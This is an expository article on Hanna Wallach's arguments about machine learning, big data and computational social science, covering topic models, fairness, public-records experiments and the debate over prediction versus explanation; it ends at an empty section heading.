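# Hanna Wallach on Machine Learning, Big Data and the Social Sciences

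## Hanna Wallach and the origins of the two essays

Hanna Wallach is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York City. In December 2014 she gave a talk about applying machine learning to data about people, and a week later she published it as an essay. She returned to the subject in 2018 in an article for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. In both essays, she argues that this kind of work needs the social sciences' questions and methods, and their experience with the ethics of studying people.

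*Machine Learning* (Brand, Koch and Xu, 2019), an overview for social scientists, defines machine learning as a statistical and computational approach to extracting patterns and trends from data. In *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, a TWIML podcast interview from early 2019, Wallach gives the example of a lender that has old applications, each labeled "loan" or "no loan". A developer chooses a type of model and an objective, usually the share of labels the model gets right, and the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model scores well on the old applications. The lender can then run new applications through the model. Other methods look for structure in data without using labels.

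Wallach's 2018 article defines computational social science as "the study of social phenomena using digitized information and computational and statistical methods" (quoted in Field 2023, *NLP for Computational Social Science*). According to *Computational social science and social computing*, an article in the journal *Machine Learning*, social scientists supply the context, the questions worth asking and knowledge of where data come from, while statisticians and computer scientists supply the models and tools. The field uses social data, meaning data that record people's attributes, actions and interactions, such as votes or emails.

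### From documents to social processes

British pupils of Wallach's generation chose at 15 or 16 whether to give up mathematics or essay writing. Wallach wanted to continue with both and found the choice difficult, but she chose the sciences. As an undergraduate, she read a magazine article about Duncan Watts's research on small-world networks, in which a few steps connect almost any two members. Before then, she recalled in *Computational Social Science* (2016), it had never occurred to her that mathematics and computers could be used to study social phenomena.

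Her doctorate at Cambridge, under David MacKay, was on Bayesian latent variable models of text. In Bayesian statistics the researcher states assumptions as probabilities and revises them as data come in; a latent variable is something that the data do not record and that the researcher has to infer. The models she worked on most were topic models, which treat a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of probabilities over words:

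p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document), summed over all topics.

Suppose an email is 80 percent about roads and 20 percent about budgets, and "asphalt" makes up 1 percent of the words in the roads topic and none in the budgets topic. The expected share of "asphalt" in the email is then 0.8 percent. In practice, the researcher starts with only the words, without naming any topics in advance. An algorithm then uses the words that tend to occur together to estimate the share of each topic in each email and the probability of each word in each topic.

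This makes it hard to judge the quality of a topic model, and Wallach was already turning to people outside computer science for help. *Text Analysis for Science and Innovation Policy* (2010), a talk at Harvard, describes an analysis of 1,016 patent abstracts on carbon nanotechnology. With the usual settings, the topics filled up with "the", "a" and "of". She fixed this by letting some topics be more common than others across the whole collection, so that one topic collected the filler words and the rest became readable ("carbon, nanotubes, catalyst"). For another collection, two experts from the US National Institutes of Health helped to judge 150 topics and sort the poor ones by type of fault. One bad topic had mixed insomnia with SARS. Wallach and her collaborators then built an automatic score from how often a topic's top words appear in the same documents. They needed the experts' judgments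 to show that the score worked. Of the 20 topics that scored worst, 17 were bad, and of the 20 that scored best, 18 were good. In the same talk, Wallach quoted Julia Lane of the National Science Foundation, who wanted social scientists to help establish what data on scientific activity mean.

Wallach told TWIML that during her doctorate she realized she was interested in the "underlying social process" of people communicating through documents, rather than in analyzing documents for their own sake. She came to break such a process into three parts: who interacts with whom, what information passes between them, and how both change over time. The University of Massachusetts Amherst hired her in 2010 for its new computational social science initiative, alongside a statistician, a political scientist and a sociologist. The field was so young that Wallach called it "not (yet!) well-defined" in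 *Computational Social Science*, the opening slides for a graduate course.

Her work on local government email is a fair example of what she did there. According to unsigned notes on a talk she gave to journalists, *Lessons from computational social sciences* (2015), she used public records laws to ask every county in North Carolina for its internal email. When some counties failed to answer, the data collection became a small social science experiment. She sent half of them a plain reminder and the other half a reminder with a list of the counties that had complied. The second group answered at a much higher rate, which suggests that counties look to their neighbors when deciding how to treat such a request.

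In *Machine Learning for Complex Social Processes*, Wallach (2013) combined a topic model with a network model that places each person at a point in space, so that people who are close together are more likely to write to each other. Her version produced a separate map for each topic. In the email of New Hanover County, messages about scheduling meetings formed separate clusters, each made up of one type of employee. Messages about public signage also formed separate clusters, but these mixed the types. Wallach opened the talk by distinguishing predictive, explanatory and exploratory analyses, and this one was not predictive. She borrowed a line from the political scientists Gary King and Daniel Hopkins, that computer scientists may want the needle in the haystack, but social scientists more often want to characterize the haystack. She also did predictive work, and used a collection of declassified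 US government documents to try to model how long a document stays secret, given what it is about.

Wallach had expected to love the faculty job but did not. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), she recalls spending a summer asking people in all kinds of jobs what their days were like, and then applying to companies. Microsoft's New York laboratory, where Watts worked by then, was the only one that invited her to continue the same research.

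### The argument over big data

She arrived when "big data" was most fashionable. Social scientists had always relied on expensive surveys and interviews for data, and now people were leaving records of themselves wherever they went online. In 2009, David Lazer and colleagues wrote about collecting and analyzing data with unprecedented breadth, depth and scale. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had gone much further the year before. He wanted to throw out every theory of human behavior, "from linguistics to sociology", because he argued that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves".

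boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, quote both passages and answer Anderson with a plain no. danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who were also at Microsoft Research, wrote as scholars of society and media. They thought the term itself a poor one, since all the tweets on some topic counted as big data while far larger census files had not. What was new, in their view, was the capacity to search, combine and cross-reference, along with a widespread belief that large datasets give a higher form of knowledge. They raised six issues: what comes to count as knowledge, whether claims of objectivity hold up, whether more data are better data, what data lose outside their context, whether it is ethical to use data just because one can get them, and who has access at all.

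Twitter was their main example. Its users are a particular subset of people, so even millions of tweets don't show what "people" in general think. Nor does each account represent one user, because some people have several accounts, some share one, and some accounts are automated. Twitter reported that 40 percent of active users signed in only to read. Most researchers also worked from a feed of roughly 10 percent or 1 percent of public tweets without knowing how Twitter chose them, and a larger sample would not correct these problems.

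Other cases concerned what data means and whether people had consented to its collection. Phone records might show that someone spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but this doesn't prove that the colleagues matter more. In 2006 a Harvard-based group began collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students, without the students' knowledge, and later released them as anonymous data. Other researchers soon worked out how to identify parts of the set.

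boyd and Crawford list ways researchers can go wrong but say little about how often this happened or how much it distorted findings. Such estimates are missing partly because of the access problem they describe, since nobody outside Twitter could measure a sample's bias without knowing how the company drew it. They acknowledge that many scholars discussed Twitter's limits carefully in their papers, and that the raw numbers dominated in public discussion. They also remark that some of these pitfalls look obvious to social scientists but often surprise people from other disciplines. Wallach trained in one of those disciplines, which put her in a position to explain the pitfalls to others in it.

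### The 2014 workshop and talk

At the start of 2014, President Obama called for a 90-day review of big data. The review concluded that the technology could do harm beyond the loss of privacy, particularly through unintentionally discriminatory decisions, and recommended more technical expertise to prevent this. In response, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized a workshop on December 12, 2014, in Montreal, as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the workshop's abstract, lists their questions to the field: how a classifier can be accurate without discriminating, what "fair" would mean as a formal property, whether a model can be expressive and still easy to interpret, whether it will stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on, and whether anyone can test an existing classifier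 for compliance with a policy.

According to mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog report by one of the day's panelists, several speakers offered technical answers. Michael Tschantz presented experiments, done with Anupam Datta, that used fresh web browsers to simulate users. Simulated men were shown far more advertisements linked to jobs paying over $200,000 than otherwise identical simulated women, though the experiment could not determine whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Sorelle Friedler explained that deleting race from a résumé-sorting model does not remove its effect, because other attributes, such as zip code, carry the same information. Her group suggested ranking people within their own category and using only the percentile. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an institution had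 applied the same algorithm to everyone. Such records would make institutions more accountable, but they would not prove that the algorithm itself was fair.

Wallach's talk, "Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences", drew on her own change of field. This description relies on Microsoft Research's account, *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, not on the full text of the essay. She organized the subject under four headings: data, questions, models and findings. The account quotes her at length on data. She said computer scientists were enthusiastic about the size of big data, but for bias, fairness and inclusion "perhaps" they should pay attention to how granular it is. A large collection may contain many smaller datasets for which "average-case statistical patterns may not hold".

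A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose a model is right about 96 percent of the 9,500 people in a majority and 60 percent of the 500 in a minority. Its overall accuracy is (9,500 × 0.96 + 500 × 0.60) / 10,000, or 94.2 percent, which will please a developer who looks only at that number. If the developer doubles the number of majority records and nothing else changes, overall accuracy rises to 95.1 percent with no improvement for the minority. Wallach had experienced the problem herself. She is British and has a lisp, and she told TWIML that speech recognition systems had often failed to recognize her speech some five years earlier, at about the time of the talk.

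One can compute the accuracy for each group separately, but the number of groups makes this remedy hard to apply. Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide a population into more than a million possible combinations, most of them with few members or none, and no calculation can determine which ones deserve attention. Choosing them requires some knowledge of the society behind the data, such as who has suffered discrimination and how. This is a good reason to involve social scientists, although it leaves open how much they will be able to do.

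Wallach published the essay, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, on December 19, 2014; Microsoft Research's listing describes it as a near transcript of the talk. In the Microsoft Research conversation, she says that she left the workshop meaning to spend about a day a week on fairness, accountability and transparency, and that the subject then kept growing. In early 2018 the company asked her to co-chair its internal working group on fairness. Her earlier account to TWIML describes a more gradual change. She had been using machine learning to study society, noticed how common it was becoming within society, and began to study its effects. She adds that the move came naturally because she had long worked to bring more women into computing, including as a co-founder of the Women in Machine Learning workshop.

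Microsoft Research now lists Wallach as a vice president and distinguished scientist in its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. She also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a team she founded in 2022. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC*, the team draws on measurement theory from the social sciences to assess AI systems.

### Later statements of the same concern

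Wallach returned to the theme in 2016, in the concluding chapter of *Computational Social Science: Discovery and Prediction*, a collection edited by the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez. Citing her 2014 essay, she observes that "big data" used to mean the massive datasets of physics and biology, but had come to mean mostly granular records of individual people's everyday lives. She is hopeful about collaboration but also discusses the obstacles to it. Gu (2017) summarizes them in *Book Review Computational Social Science*. According to Gu, the disciplines differ in their norms, incentives and research goals: computer scientists who study an online platform often want to improve the user's experience or bring in revenue, while social scientists use the same data to ask "why".

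Gu found that the rest of the book had not closed this gap. In one chapter, a team collected more than 40 million tweets about protests in Turkey and Ukraine and found that activity rose around key events. To learn whether social media had drawn people into the protests, the team had to interview protesters. Two of the 16 they interviewed had first heard of the protests on social media.

In a February 2017 talk, announced in AAAS's *Computational Social Science* (2017), Wallach asked how researchers can draw responsible, fair conclusions from granular social data. She gave her answer in the title of the 2018 article, *Computational Social Science ≠ Computer Science + Social Data*.

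## Her argument about goals, models and data

The 2018 article is a short opinion piece that its publisher labels "un-reviewed". Wallach argues that researchers can't expect to do social science just by running the usual machine learning methods on social data. She compares the goals, models and data of computer scientists and social scientists, then considers what changes when the data are about people.

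### Goals

When Wallach moved into computational social science, she kept overhearing people from one field wonder how the other field's work counted as research. She found an explanation in Gary King and Daniel Hopkins's remark about needles and haystacks, which she had used in her 2013 talk. A search engine has to find the needle, the right page among billions. A political scientist who collects thousands of blog posts about a candidate rarely cares about any one post, and wants to know what share of them are hostile.

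The remark comes from a 2010 paper in which Hopkins and King present a method for estimating such shares. An example shows why they needed one. Suppose 10 percent of the posts are hostile, and a classifier marks 80 percent of those as hostile, but also 20 percent of the others. It is right about 80 percent of posts, which may be good enough for someone who will read the marked posts anyway. But it marks 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 26 percent, of the collection as hostile, which is 2.6 times the true share. Collecting more posts would not help, because the errors do not cancel out. A researcher who knows the two error rates can calculate the true share, (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, but someone who only wanted to classify posts would have no reason to do so.

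Wallach equates finding the needle with prediction, which uses observed data to infer missing or future data. She equates characterizing the haystack with explanation, which answers "why" or "how" questions about data already observed. (Strictly, the share of hostile posts is a description, since it involves no cause, so her second category is wider than its name.) Researchers can compare an explanation with established theories and earlier findings, or use it to develop new theories. For this reason, she says, social scientists learn to turn a question into a testable hypothesis. One of her examples is whether women are consistently excluded from long-term strategic planning at work. Another, which she tested herself, is whether a government is more likely to fulfill a public records request if it knows that similar governments have done so.

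### Models

If accuracy is all that matters, a model can be as complicated as its developer likes, and nobody has to know why its predictions are good. Wallach's example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 22 layers and millions of parameters that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. No one needs to know what any one parameter stands for. She thinks explanation is different because it concerns causes. Researchers need to connect the parts of the model to the explanation they are testing and ground them in what is already known about the world. Many social scientists therefore use Bayesian models, which have explicit assumptions that can come from theory and estimates that come with a measure of uncertainty.

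Her example of senators' votes shows how a question can shape a model. Political scientists often place each senator at a point x on a line from left to right and estimate that point from past votes:

P(yes) = σ(a × x + b)

Here b is the general popularity of the bill, a is how strongly the bill divides left from right and in which direction, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model gives each senator a single position for every subject, so it has no way to represent a conservative who regularly votes with the left on health care. Wallach wants to explain when and why senators depart from their party and ideology. In one of the two studies she cites for this, Sean Gerrish and David Blei added a term for it:

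P(yes) = σ(a × (x + Σ zθ) + b), summed over issues.

A topic model estimates θ, the share of the bill's text on each issue, and z is how far this senator moves along the line when that issue comes up. Take a conservative senator at x = 1 and a left-leaning bill with a = −1.5 and b = 0.5. The first model gives a 27 percent chance of a yes vote. If three quarters of the bill is about health care, and the senator's adjustment on that issue is −1.2, the senator's effective position on the bill falls to 0.1 and the chance of a yes vote rises to 59 percent. The researchers also assume at the outset that most adjustments are close to zero, so one odd vote is not enough to produce a large adjustment.

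A neural network trained on the same votes and bill texts might predict new votes just as well or better, but a political scientist could not pick out one of its parameters and read it as a particular senator's departure from the party line on health care. This is the strongest case for Wallach's claim about models, though even the interpretable model doesn't explain why a senator departs. Its adjustment records only when the senator does so and how far. A large employer in the home state, a donor or a sincere conviction could each produce the same number, and choosing between them takes evidence from outside the model.

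Her question about how much activity recommendations cause on sites such as Amazon and Netflix requires even more of a model. Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't answer it, because some of the people who clicked would have found the product anyway. The researcher needs to estimate how many visits would have happened without recommendations, which no website's logs contain. In another example, the question is whether faculty hiring relationships between US universities form a hierarchy that reflects social inequality, so the model has to represent those relationships over time.

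### Data about people

Wallach says that computer scientists mostly use large datasets assembled for no purpose more specific than "machine learning research". Social scientists often gather or curate data to answer a particular question, which has usually kept their datasets small. The internet has made it possible for a dataset to be both large and suited to a question. Her example is email from county governments in North Carolina. Laws in most US states require local governments to archive their records and release them on request, and in many states this includes email. She and the political scientist Bruce Desmarais wanted to know how local officials communicate with each other and with the public, and 25 of the state's 100 counties gave them more than half a million messages that department managers had sent or received over a randomly chosen three-month period.

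A dataset of this size can still yield a small sample for a particular question. *The Hyperedge Event Model* (2018) uses the collection to study who writes to whom and when, including messages from one sender to several people. For this, it analyzes only the emails from Montgomery County, where 18 managers exchanged 680 emails in three months, about 17 percent of them sent to two or more people. The researchers compared versions of their model partly by how well each predicted emails they had held back, so this exploratory work also used prediction.

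The ethical part of Wallach's argument begins with the temptation to apply computer scientists' powerful predictive models to datasets like these. The new datasets record people going about their lives, sometimes second by second, so they raise problems of privacy, fairness and accountability that a collection of handwritten digits does not. An error about a person can affect that person's life, which is more serious than the nuisance of a misread digit. A black-box model may also reinforce existing discrimination without anyone noticing. Because of the problem with averages that she had raised in 2014, researchers also have to find out whom the errors affect and how. She writes that social scientists have met these problems before, though they may be new to most computer scientists.

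She ends by arguing that researchers who apply machine learning to society should be transparent, prioritize interpretability "even in predictive contexts", analyze errors in detail and represent uncertainty. Most importantly, they should work with social scientists to understand the ethical consequences of their modeling decisions.

Wallach's discussion of models does not fully support her demand for interpretability, because she accepts there that prediction can usually do without it. Her ethical argument adds a reason for the demand, which is that other people need to be able to check how a model reached a prediction that affects someone's life. Her case therefore depends at least as much on whether interpretable models really help people to catch errors as on a sharp division between prediction and explanation, which other researchers dispute. She gives less support for her claim about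 social scientists' ethical experience, since the article contains no example of a problem that they solved.

### The North Carolina records experiment

Wallach and her colleagues built an experiment into their requests for email, following the procedure she recommends to computer scientists, which is to start with a theory, form a hypothesis, and collect data to test it. *Transparency by Conformity* (ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that US governments often fail to release records that the law says they should. Officials have a good deal of discretion, and must weigh exemptions for security and confidentiality, the cost of the work, and the legal and political risks of refusing. Earlier studies of records requests had treated each government as if it decided alone, although political scientists had long known that governments copy each other's policies. The team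 proposed that news of other counties' compliance would encourage a county to release records, both by creating competitive pressure and by settling doubts about the law in favor of release.

According to Hood (2018), in *Peer pressure produces good policy*, a newspaper column, the team first sent its request to 40 randomly chosen counties. After 40 days, eight had fully complied. The team then wrote to the other 60. Half received the same request, and half received it with a note that "a number of" other counties had already fulfilled it, followed by the names of the eight. (The notes on Wallach's talk to journalists describe these messages as reminders to counties that had not answered, but they were first requests to counties outside the pilot.)

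Collins reports the results in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent*, a news report for which both Wallach and Desmarais gave interviews. Counties that received the note responded a few days earlier on average, and 35 percent of them released emails, compared with 21 percent of the others. Both Collins and Hood say each group had 30 counties, but this cannot be exactly right, because no whole number of counties out of 30 comes to 35 or 21 percent. Groups of 31 and 29 would fit, since 11 of 31 is 35 percent and 6 of 29 is 21 percent. Those 17 counties and the eight from the pilot add up to the 25 that Wallach reports. These counts are inferred, but they are probably correct or very close.

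With groups this small, chance can easily produce such a gap. If the note had no effect, and the same 17 counties would have complied with either letter, random assignment would still put 11 or more of them in the group of 31 about 16 percent of the time, and would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 26 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a decrease of 8 percentage points to an increase of 37. If two of the 11 had refused and two more of the counties that got the plain letter had complied, the rates would have been 29 and 28 percent.

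Ben-Aaron and colleagues were more confident, reporting in their abstract that peer conformity affects both the time to a first response and the rate of complete fulfillment, with no margin of error for either. The evidence on response time may well be stronger than the evidence on complete fulfillment, since a number of days carries more information than a yes or no. An analysis that allowed for differences between counties could also narrow the range. Still, the difference between 35 and 21 percent is weak evidence on its own, and it is the figure journalists and campaigners are most likely to remember. By the standard of Wallach's fourth demand, it should be reported with its uncertainty.

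Even if the effect is real, the experiment does not show which of the two proposed causes produced it. A list of counties that have complied may make an official feel left behind, and it may also reassure the official that release is legal. Desmarais told Collins that the effect was stronger in counties bordering one of the eight, and attributed this to either more pressure or a better sense of legal standing. The finding seems to favor pressure slightly. All the counties are under the same state law, so a distant county's decision should tell an official about as much about the law as a neighbor's, unless officials trust a neighboring county's lawyers more. But comparing bordering counties with the rest splits an already small group into smaller ones.

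### A peer message that backfired

In *Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?*, the political scientist Moy (2020) tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. Moy asked roughly 1,400 city executives, mostly mayors, in all 50 states for their email. One group received a plain request. A second group also read that Americans consider it a civic duty of government to share information, but that only half of them think local governments do it well. A third read that the same request had gone to 1,400 other city executives and that a report on the results would follow. This third message lowered the response rate by 6 to 8 percentage points, though Moy had expected it to help. The appeal to duty made no detectable difference.

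By the 25th day, 244 of the 469 offices sent the plain request had responded, compared with 210 of the 471 sent the peer message. The same calculation as for North Carolina gives a drop of about 7 points, with an interval from 1 to 14. This interval is much narrower than North Carolina's and barely excludes zero. In Moy's main analysis, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 4 percent, or 7 percent after correcting for the testing of two messages. The larger experiment therefore gives better evidence for its result than the smaller one, but a skeptic could reasonably ask for it to be repeated.

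Differences between the letters resolve the apparent contradiction in the results. The North Carolina note named eight counties that had released their email, so an official who read it learned that release was possible and that others considered it acceptable. Moy's message mentioned no one who had complied, and said that someone was tracking compliance. Of the three mayors Moy interviewed afterwards, one worried that opponents might use the report at the next election, and another worried that the press might use it. Moy suggests that some mayors resisted because they felt pushed, which psychologists call reactance. Moy proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and there is little evidence for it. None of the three mayors thought the message would reduce responses, and mayors in a small follow-up survey were divided.

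The settings also differed. The North Carolina experiment dealt with the email of department managers in the counties of one state, while Moy's dealt mainly with elected mayors, under 50 different records laws. The North Carolina team recorded whether counties released the email. Moy recorded only whether an office replied, partly for ethical reasons, to spare cities the work of complying. Moy also had the approval of a university ethics board, told the mayors who was asking and why, and withdrew most requests that would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. Wallach wants computer scientists to draw on this kind of experience. In this case, though, sparing cities the work meant relying on replies, which are a poorer measure of openness than the records themselves.

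Other experiments suggest that publicity doesn't always backfire and that encouragement doesn't always work. In one described by UC Santa Barbara, researchers publicly rated half of 50 Chinese cities on how openly they shared environmental information, and the rated cities became more open. *Institutional Pressures and Bureaucratic Responsiveness* reports a test of 949 provincial-level agencies in China, in which legal and social pressure each made agencies more likely to answer on time and hand over the information. *Election Administration and Public Records Responsiveness* (2021) covers an experiment with Florida's 67 election supervisors, in which the formality of a request's language and the sender's email domain had only a marginal effect on compliance.

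Wallach asks that the structure of an explanatory model be easy to link to the explanation. The difference between two percentages is easy to interpret, and random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute that difference to the message once chance is ruled out. But "peer pressure" is an abstract concept, and each team turned it into a particular paragraph in a letter. The experiments are evidence about how those paragraphs affected the officials who received them. To claim that peer pressure makes governments more or less open, one has to assume that the paragraph represents the concept well and that other officials would react the same way. Moy's result is a good reason to doubt both assumptions.

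ben-Aaron and colleagues advise people who request records to experiment with their wording, which is sensible given how much seems to depend on it. A better test of the explanation would send some officials a list of governments that have complied, some a warning that a report will follow, some both and some neither. Detecting a gap as large as 35 against 21 percent four times out of five takes about 160 governments in each group, or more than 600 in all. North Carolina has 100 counties, so the researchers would have to work in several states, with different laws and different habits of secrecy.

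## Whether social science should put explanation before prediction

Moy had a theory about why a peer message would make mayors more likely to reply, but the effect went in the opposite direction. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, argue that social scientists pay too little attention to whether their explanations predict anything. All three were Wallach's colleagues at Microsoft Research, and their essay came out a year before her article. They treat predictive accuracy as evidence of how good an explanation is, while she treats it mainly as the standard for work that isn't explanatory.

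Social scientists usually ask whether a coefficient in a model is statistically significant and has the sign their theory predicts. A variable can pass this test and still account for almost none of the differences between people. An unthinking search for significant coefficients also produces many findings that other researchers can't reproduce.

Hofman, Sharma and Watts also criticize how researchers report predictions. They took all Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites, and used the past success of the person who first posted a link to predict how far it would spread. Using the same data and model throughout, they varied only which posts to leave out, what to count as success and how to score the result. Depending on these choices, all of them defensible, a researcher could call the predictions "extremely accurate" or would have to admit that 60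 percent of the variance was unexplained. Some researchers watch a link spread for a while before predicting its final reach. This improves accuracy, but it detects popular links early without explaining what made them popular. Hofman, Sharma and Watts therefore ask researchers to agree on tasks and scores, and to register their predictions in advance.

Many social scientists object that the pursuit of accuracy leads to complicated models that teach nobody anything. Hofman, Sharma and Watts partly agree, but point out that a researcher can find the most accurate model first and then look for a simpler one that does nearly as well. They also distinguish explanations that feel right from those that account for what happens, since a story made up after the event can feel right without doing so. They don't expect high accuracy everywhere, because even a perfect model will predict hit songs badly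 if songs become hits mostly by luck.

The best reply from Wallach's side is that an accurate model can fail as soon as someone changes the situation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this argument about models that estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of defendants are rearrested in places without support services and 20 percent in places with them, and that half of the old records come from each kind of place. A model that ignores the services predicts 25 percent for everyone. That matches the average in the old records, so testing the model on similar records would not reveal a problem, but it is too high for a county that has just introduced services for every defendant.

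### Four kinds of modeling

In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) address this problem by replacing the two categories with two dimensions. The first is how far researchers try to estimate causal effects, and the second is how much attention they give to testing predictions of outcomes. A blog post about the paper, *two cultures* (2024), briefly describes the four kinds of modeling that these dimensions produce. Requests for government email can illustrate all four.

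Descriptive modeling summarizes a situation, such as the share of North Carolina counties that released their email. Explanatory modeling estimates the effect of changing something, as Wallach and her colleagues did by adding a list of compliant counties to half of their letters. Predictive modeling forecasts outcomes in similar circumstances, such as which counties will comply if the same letter goes out next year. Integrative modeling forecasts outcomes in circumstances that have changed, whether by themselves or because someone intervened, such as how mayors in other states will respond to a differently worded letter. Moy found that the North Carolina result alone was a poor guide to that. Hofman, Watts and colleagues want computational social scientists to do more integrative modeling, and to label each piece of research with the kind of modeling it uses.

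In this scheme, characterizing the haystack counts as description. Lundberg, Brand and Jeon (2022) classify a very similar case the same way in *Researcher reasoning meets computational capacity*, a review of machine learning for social scientists. Gary King and colleagues had 43,757 social media posts by people the Chinese government employed to spread propaganda. They labeled 200 by hand and used Hopkins and King's method to estimate the share of each type in the whole collection. Roughly 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading and did not engage in arguments about the Communist Party. Lundberg and colleagues call this finding "descriptive evidence". It does not explain why the government prefers cheerleading.

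Under Wallach's own definitions, inferring the labels of the unread posts counts as prediction, because those labels are missing data, and the value of the result depends on its accuracy. A political scientist who wants to characterize a haystack may not need an interpretable model, as long as a hand-labeled sample shows how far off the estimated shares are likely to be. Finding the needle and characterizing the haystack are therefore both uses of prediction, and the contrast between them does not support the claim that explanation needs its own kind of model.

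The social scientists Justin Grimmer, Margaret Roberts and Brandon Stewart do not rank explanation and prediction. They list four tasks for machine learning in social science: discovering concepts, measuring how common they are, estimating causal effects and making predictions. They call their approach "agnostic" because they judge a method by how well it performs the task at hand, not by whether it is the true model of the data. For example, a topic model may help a researcher notice a theme in senators' speeches but be a poor measure of how often senators raise it. They also expect researchers to go back and forth between data and theory, a looser procedure than the hypothesis testing that Wallach recommends to computer scientists. She could accept most of this, but researchers must still decide which task is worth doing, and she thinks social scientists are better trained for that.

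### Reading an effect off a black-box model

Lundberg and colleagues offer a more direct challenge to Wallach's claim about models. They think social scientists are often too comfortable with regression coefficients. In a simple regression, a coefficient is the change in the predicted outcome when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A researcher can get an equivalent number from a model with millions of parameters without looking at any of them. The procedure is to predict the outcome for every case, add one to the variable of interest, predict again, and average the differences:

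average effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(x + 1, z) − f(x, z)], summed over all n cases.

Here f is the model, x is the variable of interest, and z is everything else the model uses about the case.

In an invented example, a black-box model predicts whether a county will release its email from its population, its budget and the number of neighboring counties that have already released theirs. County A has no such neighbors, and having one would raise its predicted chance of release from 20 to 35 percent. County B has one, and a second would raise its chance from 40 to 46 percent. County C has three, and a fourth would leave its chance at 60 percent. The increases are 15, 6 and 0 percentage points, an average of 7. A regression with a single straight-line term for neighbors would give every county the same increase and miss that the first neighbor matters most. The researcher could add a curve to the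 regression, but would have to think of it beforehand.

Calling the 7 points an effect requires further assumptions. Counties with compliant neighbors may be in prosperous regions where every county can afford a records clerk, and the clerks could be the cause. The researcher has to assume that no such unmeasured factor affects both the neighbors and the county, which statisticians call unconfoundedness. The researcher also has to assume that the neighbors influence the county, not the reverse. The data must include otherwise similar counties with different numbers of compliant neighbors, or some of the model's estimates will be extrapolations to counties unlike any in the data. The regression requires the same causal assumptions, and the relationship it models must also be roughly linear.

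Lundberg and colleagues describe a real case in which an estimate depends on such an assumption. Chalfin and colleagues estimated that Philadelphia would have 4.81 percent fewer police shootings if it replaced the tenth of its officers most prone to shoot with average ones. But if those officers shoot more often because they get the most dangerous assignments, their replacements will shoot more often too, however accurate the predictions are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom *two cultures* quotes, similarly argues that a causal model determines what the researcher has to adjust for, and an uninterpretable algorithm can then safely make the predictions.

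This argument defeats the claim that an explanatory model must have parameters that people can read. Wallach's side still has two good replies. One is that a model tuned for accuracy may barely use the variable of interest if a related variable predicts the outcome equally well. The average difference will then be near zero, whatever the true effect is. Some methods deal with this problem. When Dube and colleagues studied how pay affects the time it takes to fill online tasks, they used one that predicts both pay and time.

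The other reply is that the procedure needs an interpretable input to raise. In Gerrish and Blei's study of senators, a topic model estimated how much of each bill was about health care. A neural network that takes in raw text has no input for that amount, so a researcher can't raise "health care" by one unit without first finding a way to measure it. An explanation therefore does need interpretable quantities, but they can be in the question and the inputs, and the model itself can be a black box.

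### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Watts, ran the kind of common test that Hofman, Sharma and Watts had called for. They used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, and that researchers had used in more than 750 journal articles. The organizers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and grit, the household's eviction and material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or taken part in job training.

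The organizers scored each team by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11 percent. A simple regression came close to the best models and beat many of the others. It used four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all of them made large errors on the same few families.

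Salganik and colleagues see three ways to reconcile these scores with the 750 articles. Researchers may understand children's lives poorly, prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, or the existing understanding may be correct but lack a theory of why lives are so hard to predict.

Low prediction scores don't refute a causal claim. Suppose tutoring raises a child's grade average by 0.1 points, and grades have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 0.7. If half the children receive tutoring, it accounts for about half of 1 percent of the variance in grades, so knowing who received it hardly helps predict anyone's grades. But an experiment with 5,000 children in each group would measure the effect to within about 0.03 points. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about school classes, where one can estimate a class's average score well and still predict each student's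 score badly.

The challenge is therefore weak evidence against any particular causal finding in those articles, but strong evidence against the claim that the measured variables largely determine how a child's life turns out. It supports Hofman, Sharma and Watts, because hundreds of articles had not established how small the predictable part was. It can't show how much of the rest is luck, since better data might have raised the scores. It also supports Wallach's demand for interpretability in predictive work, because the complicated models here were harder to understand and only slightly more accurate than simple ones.

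### Language models as forecasters

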